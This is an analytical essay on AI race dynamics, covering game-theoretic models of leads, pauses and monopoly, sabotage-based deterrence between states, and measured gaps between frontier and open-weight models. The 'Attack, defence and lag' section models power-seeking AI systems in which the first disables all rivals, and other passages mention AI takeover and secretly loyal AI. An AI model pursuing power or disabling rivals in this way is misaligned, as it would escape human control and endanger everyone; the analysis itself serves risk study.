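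Laggards also give up less quickly when progress is uncertain. In a model where the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize, Vickers found that both players try hardest when they are close. Once one takes the lead, it will very probably win and it eases off, but the laggard still makes some effort. If the field narrowed in this way, AI development might slow down without any agreement to do so.

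### Whether the gap between two firms widens

AI developers compete for one model generation after another rather than for a single prize. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink over time, and found that it tends to move in whichever direction gives the firms the greater combined payoff.

A leader works harder than a laggard when it would lose more from being caught than the laggard would gain by catching up, which is also why the monopolist bids more. Suppose two level firms earn 4 each, while a clear leader would earn 9 and the laggard nothing. The leader would lose 5 if the laggard caught up, and the laggard would gain 4, so the leader works harder and the gap tends to persist or grow. If the leader instead earned 6 and the laggard 1, the leader would lose only 2 and the laggard would gain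 3, so the laggard would work harder and the gap would tend to close.

The cost of research can outweigh this effect. Budd and colleagues found cases where the laggard worked harder even though every other influence they identified favoured the leader.

In his thesis, Vickers had already examined a sequence of races between two firms. If the firm with higher costs earns nothing, as when firms compete fiercely on price, the leader wins every round. If that firm still earns something, leadership can alternate. He offered the link between price wars and growing dominance as a conjecture. The link matters for AI because INET compared the AI market in 2024 to textbook price competition. In this model, low prices let one firm pull away, so they are not a reliable sign that a market will stay competitive.

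Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, found that a leader can pull further ahead of a laggard even when their combined profit never changes. Each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses between two approaches, one slightly more promising. If both choose the same approach, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose differently, since it can catch up only if it succeeds where the leader fails. In equilibrium the laggard chooses the less promising approach more often than the leader, and on average falls further behind.

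Cabral's result holds only if the two approaches are nearly equal, because if one is much better, both firms choose it. He also doubted that the result would extend to more than two players, comparing the problem to sailing, where a boat can protect its lead by shadowing one opponent but cannot shadow several. Since frontier AI has several developers, some may gain from unusual research that the leader has no time to copy.

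### A lead that speeds up research

The AI-specific argument is that recursive self-improvement could cause a lead to compound, since the developer with the best AI would build the next system soonest. INET called this an intelligence feedback loop and warned that it might let one developer pull far ahead.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a six-month lead could give one AI project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. In his example, which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote in a draft paper, one project reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival. Each project then needs nine months to reach the crossover point, after which progress is much faster, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence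 three months before the rival reaches the crossover point.

The lead in this example stays at six months, but the gap in capability grows. Suppose capability can be measured on a single scale. If it doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead is always twice as capable as its rival. If AI research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable.

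For the lead to grow in months as well, the follower would have to take longer than the leader did to make the same progress, perhaps because the leader could buy more chips and kept its best systems to itself. The lead would shrink if the follower copied the leader's methods or stole its models. Faster research does little if progress has to wait for chips or for experiments that take a fixed time. A compounding lead therefore requires that AI can greatly accelerate research and that the results stay inside the company. Both conditions can be partly tested by measuring the gaps between developers and the speed of their research.

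Forethought's researchers took the danger seriously but thought governments could prevent it. One of their proposals would require the leader to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms. At the 4.1-fold annual growth in raw computing power that INET reported, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the rule would be loose at first. Because it limits the gap in capability rather than in time, the lag it allows would get shorter as progress accelerated. Somebody would have to force the leader to sell before it became too powerful to be forced.

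### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) presents an extreme version of the argument. If the first project to build AGI can make its AI reliably do what it is told, the project must decide whose instructions the AI follows. By default, its own governing board will have final authority. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board could control systems able to run nearly all of the economy, disarm other countries' militaries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board might choose to share that power, but the choice would be its own, and the project would in effect be a world government.

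Forethought presented the field narrowing to one developer as one possibility to take seriously, alongside slow change, a takeover by AI and a coordinated global response. How likely this is depends on how fast progress is after AGI, how far it goes, and how much of it one project can achieve without outsiders. The researchers said nobody yet knows these things.

In their view, a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government has much more force and can monitor or seize it. They expected a government to step in if a company came close, which would produce a hurried state project. Other countries could resist a state project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, and could demand access to its models. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, particularly if it included the whole chip supply chain.

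The threat of monopoly might therefore provoke enough resistance to prevent it. But Forethought also warned that excluded countries might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack the project. Such actions could bring back an open race or start a war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies might more or less voluntarily merge into it. In December 2026, the government was more involved than when he wrote, but the companies that signed the White House Accord remained separate.

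### Attack, defence and lag

A large lead produces a monopoly only if the leader can use it in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this with a simple model of AI systems that pursue power for themselves, and ask whether the first such system will disable all others.

Suppose that the second system starts a lag L after the first and that both take the same time T to become able to act. The first then needs a further time A to prepare an attack, and the second needs a time D to prepare a defence that works. The attack is ready at T + A and the defence at L + T + D, so the first system wins if

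A < L + D

Both systems take the same time T to become able to act, so T doesn't affect which one wins. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses because it started later. If defence is slower than attack, even a tiny lead is enough for the attacker to win.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treated these times as uncertain and calculated the chance of a single winner. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner was almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the chance was about 0.3 per cent. Raising the lag in the second case to 30 days increased the chance to about 75 per cent. Small differences in lag can therefore matter a great deal when attack and defence take weeks, but nobody knows whether they would take that long.

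The first system must also have a motive to attack. It may hold back if failure would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade, or if it isn't sure that it is ahead. More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because it must defeat every one of them. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it would have a 73 per cent chance of defeating all three in a field of three rivals.

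These models leave out much of what a contest between companies or states would involve. Each system makes one decision, and none can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defended leaving out bargaining by arguing that a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway, though they allowed that large gains from trade might persuade it to keep a deal. They also assumed that timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds, and so disagreed with Bostrom that a late burst of progress favours the leader. They accepted that the shape of progress would matter if success depended on how capable each side was.

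More developers would probably mean shorter lags, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The two philosophers thought this made a single winner less likely, but also saw that having more developers would make it harder for everyone to agree not to build such systems.

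## The case that a middle arrangement can last

An agreement breaks down when a developer cheats and gets far ahead before the others can respond, and a monopoly forms when nobody can restrain the leader in time. People who expect a middle arrangement to last think a few developers watching one another could prevent both. Their best formal support is the model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment.

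### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two years at half speed add as much as one year at full speed. The safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change. The shared disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

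Until a disaster strikes, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so if both race, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs them nothing, and they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to restrain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

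Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they move along it together at speed g, they face no danger, but their profits grow at g(α − β) instead of α − β, which is lower by (1 − g)(α − β). If they race, they face a hazard that may climb as they move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. Pacing together is better than racing together if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β).

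A leader loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If it drops to speed g while the rival races, it loses growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit as fast as before. Even a short slowdown alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

| Effective hazard | Both firms always race | Both firms pace along the threshold |
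|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so both outcomes are possible. Pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40 per unit of a firm's current profit rate, and racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

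Whether a leading firm gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does after catching up. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, its rival is at 0.1, and the leader slows to the speed of safety until the rival is level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down is worth 0.340 to it, less than the 0.345 from racing all along. If the rival paces instead, slowing down is worth 0.370.

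The model's unit of time is arbitrary, but its cutoffs can be expressed as annual rates. Suppose that racing raises a company's profit at 30 per cent a year, that a rival's racing lowers it at 20 per cent a year, and that safety moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5 and 15 per cent a year. Companies that put the danger of racing below 5 per cent a year would race whatever they had promised. The cutoffs also rise in proportion to the growth at stake. If AI progress moved profits three times as fast, as it might in a boom, pacing would require three times the danger.

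### Threats and promises

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm departs from it, as in the repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much to the firms as racing together. The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable, because within it racing is a firm's best choice once the agreement has collapsed. If the hazard were greater, a firm might prefer not to carry out the threat.

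Patience mattered a great deal in the repeated games behind the case for breakdown, because the cheat enjoyed a period of extra profit before anyone reacted. Here that period has shrunk to nothing. The rival sees the breach at once and has the same top speed, so the cheat never gains a lead at all, and in the example both firms drop from 0.40 to 0.345. (When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a while, pacing became harder to sustain.)

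Between the two cutoffs, the firms face a coordination problem. Unlike a player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each firm wants to slow down if it expects its rival to, so a public commitment could be enough to move both from racing to slowing down. But each firm wants its rival to slow down whatever its own plans are, so a promise to slow down is only weak evidence that the firm will do it.

Some developers talk as if they were in this position. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

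### Why a leader may refuse to wait

Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models continue to pose risk until safety work catches up. At distance D above the threshold, that takes time D/g, where g is the rate at which safety catches up. A firm that waits gives up growth while still exposed to the risk. If safety is far enough behind, the leading firm loses more by waiting than it gains, so it keeps racing even though it knows the danger.

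With the example's numbers, two firms at the same level will pause if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold and race if they are further above it. If they race from the threshold, they reach that point in 1.3 units of time. Two companies could therefore keep an agreement made early but not the same agreement made late, even though the danger would have grown in the meantime.

A long lead has a similar effect, so restraint is easiest when the two are nearly level. While the leader in the example paces and its rival races, the leader's profit stays constant, because its half-speed progress adds as much as the rival's progress takes away. Constant profit for ever would be worth 1/3 (about 0.333), less than the 0.345 from racing, so the wait is worthwhile only because both pace once the rival catches up. If the leader starts on the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.29, catching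 up takes too long and the leader does better to race for ever, even if the rival would have paced after drawing level.

Firms give up less by pacing themselves when safety work is faster. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.6 moves from the range where both outcomes are possible to the range where universal racing can't survive. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety work that advances almost as fast as the firms can race does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium, so the firms could still be stuck racing, each waiting for the other to slow down.

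### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about this, and one optimistic firm can be enough to break the agreement. If one firm in the example put the effective hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would value racing at 1/2.4, or about 0.417. That is more than the 0.40 from pacing, so it would leave the agreement, and the other firm would have to follow.

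In the model, the only benefit of a lead is higher profit. A lead doesn't drive the rival out of business, speed up the leader's research, or win a prize that only one firm can have. Both firms have the same top speed, so a firm that breaks the agreement can't outrun a rival that responds.

The number of firms is probably a smaller problem than it seems. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that develop at full speed until they stop, and can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when another stops, none continues past the point where the rate of profit growth from further progress no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. This holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and then have the same reason to stop. But the argument requires the model to cover every firm, including newcomers and foreign developers.

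That paper also shows that the good outcome is fragile. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust when each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has less reason to stop first. In the September model, firms can resume whenever they like, so slowing down first is less risky.

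Even when firms cooperate, their interests differ from the public's, so a stable arrangement between them may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh found cases in which two firms do better than pacing if they take turns developing dangerously, each letting the other have its share of risky growth.

### Why the models disagree

Gan's model of three racing companies predicted that a voluntary speed limit would fail, and a prize for one winner created most of the pressure to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize the same role in a race to AGI. In its model, players in a "suicide region" rush to deploy although the expected result, counting the risk, is negative. They do so because a player who may lose everything by being second gains little by waiting. The region disappears if enough of the winner's gains go to the losers.

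Yet a prize alone doesn't break an agreement. If the rival matches every acceleration immediately, the cheat gets no head start and no better chance of winning. The prize endangers the agreement when the rival's response is delayed by secrecy, a slow decision or a lack of chips. The developers in Gan's model can never respond to one another, which amounts to an infinite delay, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face no delay. The two results are therefore compatible, and the question is how long the delay would be in AI development.

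Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, looked at a case in between, where two countries that each want control over advanced AI consider pausing together. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

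Monitoring can deter cheating without being very good. A country that cheats with a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as if it kept the agreement. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so an agreement is possible as long as enough monitoring to deter cheating costs less than that. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, that much monitoring costs about 0.86.

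Whether a middle arrangement lasts also depends on how bad a race would be for the winner. Many models of an AI race assume that winning is worthwhile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead allows the costs of the race to exceed the benefits of winning. It models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and gives the cost thresholds above which a moratorium is in each state's own interest. Governments would have to be convinced that the actual costs exceed those thresholds, which the model can't show.

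### The threat of sabotage

States could also restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restated the case and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

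The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals. They could not safely rely on its promises, so they would rather sabotage its project first, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by force. At present they could probably succeed, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and disruption at a few chokepoints in the chip supply chain could delay a project for months or years. If every state knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

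MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would act before its rival succeeded. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, among them a clear red line, visible attacks and weapons that would very probably work. They thought that AI lacked four of the seven and might lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that some of these features don't matter for a policy of pre-emption, because sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and states don't need to be able to retaliate after a first strike.

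That reply does not answer the hardest objections. One is that AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival never sees a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They also argued that a vague line can still deter, citing American generals who have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive. David Abecassis, whose MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* found the proposed regime unlikely to be effective or stable, objected that this kind of AI-run development might take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections have it taking months to years.

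Another objection is that the threat may be a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney noted that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He added that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

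If leaders did take the threat seriously, bad information could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. The officials could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, which would leave little trace in chips or buildings. Because each side knows the other may misjudge it, each has a reason to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

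Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor information is dangerous but blamed the race itself, which would frighten states with or without a doctrine. They are partly right, and their proposals for shared red lines, inspections and gradual escalation would probably make panic less likely. But the doctrine also asks states not to harden their data centres drastically against sabotage, and states that feel threatened are likely to harden them anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper sees deterrence as a way to slow AI progress for a while, since a permanent halt is implausible.

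Some analysts would rather make states less fearful of their rivals. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a rival could gain total dominance. He proposed that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each monitor the other closely, keep pace in development and protect its infrastructure. In his view, the nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty that it could still retaliate after an attack, which is closer to resilience than to pre-emption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, makes a related proposal that aims neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. These strategies could keep any one state from dominating, but they would do little to stop an open race, because each state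 would still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### Several powers that check one another

Within one country or alliance, the balance-of-power argument is that several AI developers discourage each other from misconduct. Forethought's researchers gave this as a reason to prefer several Western projects to one. Rival developers have the technical skill to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. They examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. They would also be more likely to detect an AI trained to be secretly loyal to its makers.

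The number of projects also affects their relationship with government. Any AGI project will work closely with the state, and a president's attention is limited. A single project would get most of it, and the line between project and government could disappear. Several projects would remain separate centres of power, which would make it harder for any group to use AI to seize control of the country.

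*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay presenting funding priorities of the Foresight Institute, adds that concentrating power creates its own dangers. Ambitious people fight to control an organisation that holds all the power, and the ruthless have an advantage. A single project is a single point of failure and a very tempting target for theft, and the prospect of one might drive rival powers to attack first. The essay also describes the risks of a world with many AI powers, where more actors could get dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, some might keep attempting a takeover, and all might fail to cooperate even where each would gain.

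These arguments show why people might want several developers, but the arrangement lasts only if someone acts on that preference. For example, a competition authority could block a merger, customers could split their orders, or followers could side with one another against the leader. Checks also work only while the followers are close enough to understand the leader's systems and offer a real alternative, which a rival two years behind can't do.

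Closeness between rivals can also reduce safety, however. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety. Fudenberg and Koh's near equals find pacing easiest because, unlike Armstrong's teams, they can respond to each other. A balance of power with no limit on speed protects against monopoly but risks an open race, so it needs some form of pacing as well. Forethought's researchers thought that regulation could contain much of the racing between Western projects, but they were uncertain, and such regulation would not bind China.

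### Lasting long enough

A middle arrangement can succeed much more easily if it only has to survive a dangerous period. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM on these terms. Nuclear deterrence has had to work for decades, but they argue that MAIM only has to hold off a bid for superintelligence "for some years", until states can build a regime with better verification. Forethought's researchers place the critical period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the risk of catastrophe first appears and safety work is particularly valuable.

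Gan's second model gives a rough idea of how long a pause might last. In his example, the follower starts six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at full speed, because it copies less from the leader as the gap closes and has to rely more on its own research. During a joint pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding computing power, so the later a secret programme began, the faster it would close the gap. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. This leaves less time to respond, so more monitoring is necessary. In month 18.9, monitoring costs as much as each country gains from cooperating (1.5 in the model), and after that the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

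The agreement could hold until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. If both sides made a verified promise to do the same safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months instead of the original 18.9. These periods are far shorter than the pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Plan A includes chip counts and audits, which might make monitoring cheaper than Gan assumed. Because growth in computing power shortens the agreement, a joint limit on new chips would also help it last longer.

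A fixed end date is less of a problem for a pause than for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A follower that cheats just before the scheduled restart gains little, because the leader resumes work before the follower can overtake it. With Gan's numbers, a pause fixed at 25 months could probably hold to the end. By month 18.9, only about six months would remain, and a cheating follower would need almost seven to catch up. This relies on Gan's assumption that a follower benefits from cheating only if it overtakes the leader. A follower that only wanted to narrow the gap might still cheat.

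The argument depends on the dangerous period ending. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a joint pause of 12 months and 7 per cent after one of 24 months. These figures are for the case where the first country to finish makes the world safe for both, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other's. If the second country's project stays dangerous until it also finishes, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. A temporary arrangement allows time for safety work, but that time reduces the risk much less if one side does not use what the other learns.

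## Whether leads in AI grow or close

In Gan's model, both countries will pause only while the follower is too far behind to overtake quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader will slow down only when its rival is close. The models differ on which gap is best, but in both, whether an agreement holds depends largely on the size of the gap and how fast it could change.

The gap between the leader and its followers also matters to people who expect no agreement to hold. A lead that compounds favours a monopoly, even if developers have signed an agreement. If followers can catch up within weeks, an open race is more likely, because a lead gives no one time to be careful and an agreement would have to bind every new developer that reaches the frontier. A small, steady gap favours a lasting group of rivals, because the followers are close enough to restrain the leader and the leader still has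 a little time to be careful.

### Changes at the top

First place has changed several times among the leading American AI companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines many test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the index at its launch in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in February 2026, four points ahead of its closest competitor, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Google then released no new model of that size for more than seven months and fell out of the top three.

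Google caught up with OpenAI in a single release. Its new model scored 53 at the end of September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 12 points above Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Three weeks later, the standings were 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Google's and OpenAI's best models and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tied at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

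These snapshots may miss some changes in the lead, but they show Google in front in February and Anthropic in front in October, with a Chinese developer ahead of two of the three big American companies. Google recovered after falling out of the top three, which would be unlikely if leads compounded quickly. But Google has far more money and chips than most followers, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller company could do the same.

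### How far the followers are behind

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the best measured, because anyone can test open-weight models. It is also a fair proxy for the gap between American and Chinese developers, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first scored as high to when the open model became available to download. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, which is the three-month figure. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next release, then drops, so it rose even though Moonshot had no setback in between.

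The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so the lag at launch was 52 days if measured by what the company could do rather than by what others could download.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

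Competitors had closed most of their gap with OpenAI by December 2024, according to a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By that December, DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Followers are further behind on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, it reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after that finding, so the cyber gap may have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months in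 the institute's own tests of slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and followers seem to benefit more from this than leaders. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true lag for public models.

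Still, none of these series shows the lag growing steadily, and since the start of 2025 none shows it vanishing. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. So far, a steady lag best fits the record of public models.

### What a lag in months is worth

As Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart illustrated, the same lag in months is a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If ability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *m* months behind trails by a factor of

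2^(m/d)

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

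At that pace, a three-month lead lets the leader manage tasks 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as long as the follower can. When the leader can manage a 27-hour task, the follower can manage one of about 15 hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lead would be a factor of 3.2, and the follower could manage a task of only about eight and a half hours.

| Lag | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every 0.9 months |
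|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 12 times | 150 times |

For the factor to stay the same, the lag has to halve whenever the pace doubles. The lag also has to halve to keep the gap the same when ability isn't measured in doublings. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which equaled 8 points on its index of many pooled benchmarks. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal 16 points.

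Which of the two measures matters depends on the danger. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's calculation, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack before the follower has a defence, so the relevant measure is the lag in days. The factor by which the leader is ahead matters more for whether a follower can check the leader's work or sell customers something nearly as good.

The formula can also mislead when the two sides improve at different rates. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind, with a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. At the closed models' rate, that lag is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.74, and open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling every month. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer doubling time for the most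 capable models is 3.6 months, shorter than Mozilla's 3.9 for open ones, and on those figures open models would not be gaining. The expected catch-up depends on which months the fit includes, so it is weak evidence that the gap is about to close.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A lead compounds only if the leader's AI speeds up its research by more than the followers' AI speeds up theirs.

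The strongest evidence of any speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal test scores and data on computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

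METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up continuing for another year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the 80 per cent figure to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (the total was 1.9 times, and 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

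Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips and on experiments that take time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, progress could have sped up by much less.

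By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

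The two statements may not conflict. He spoke several weeks later, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up if research is also getting harder or if AI replaces work that people would otherwise have done. The report is the better evidence because it compares the rate of progress with that of earlier years. An executive describing a successful product also has reason to overstate its contribution.

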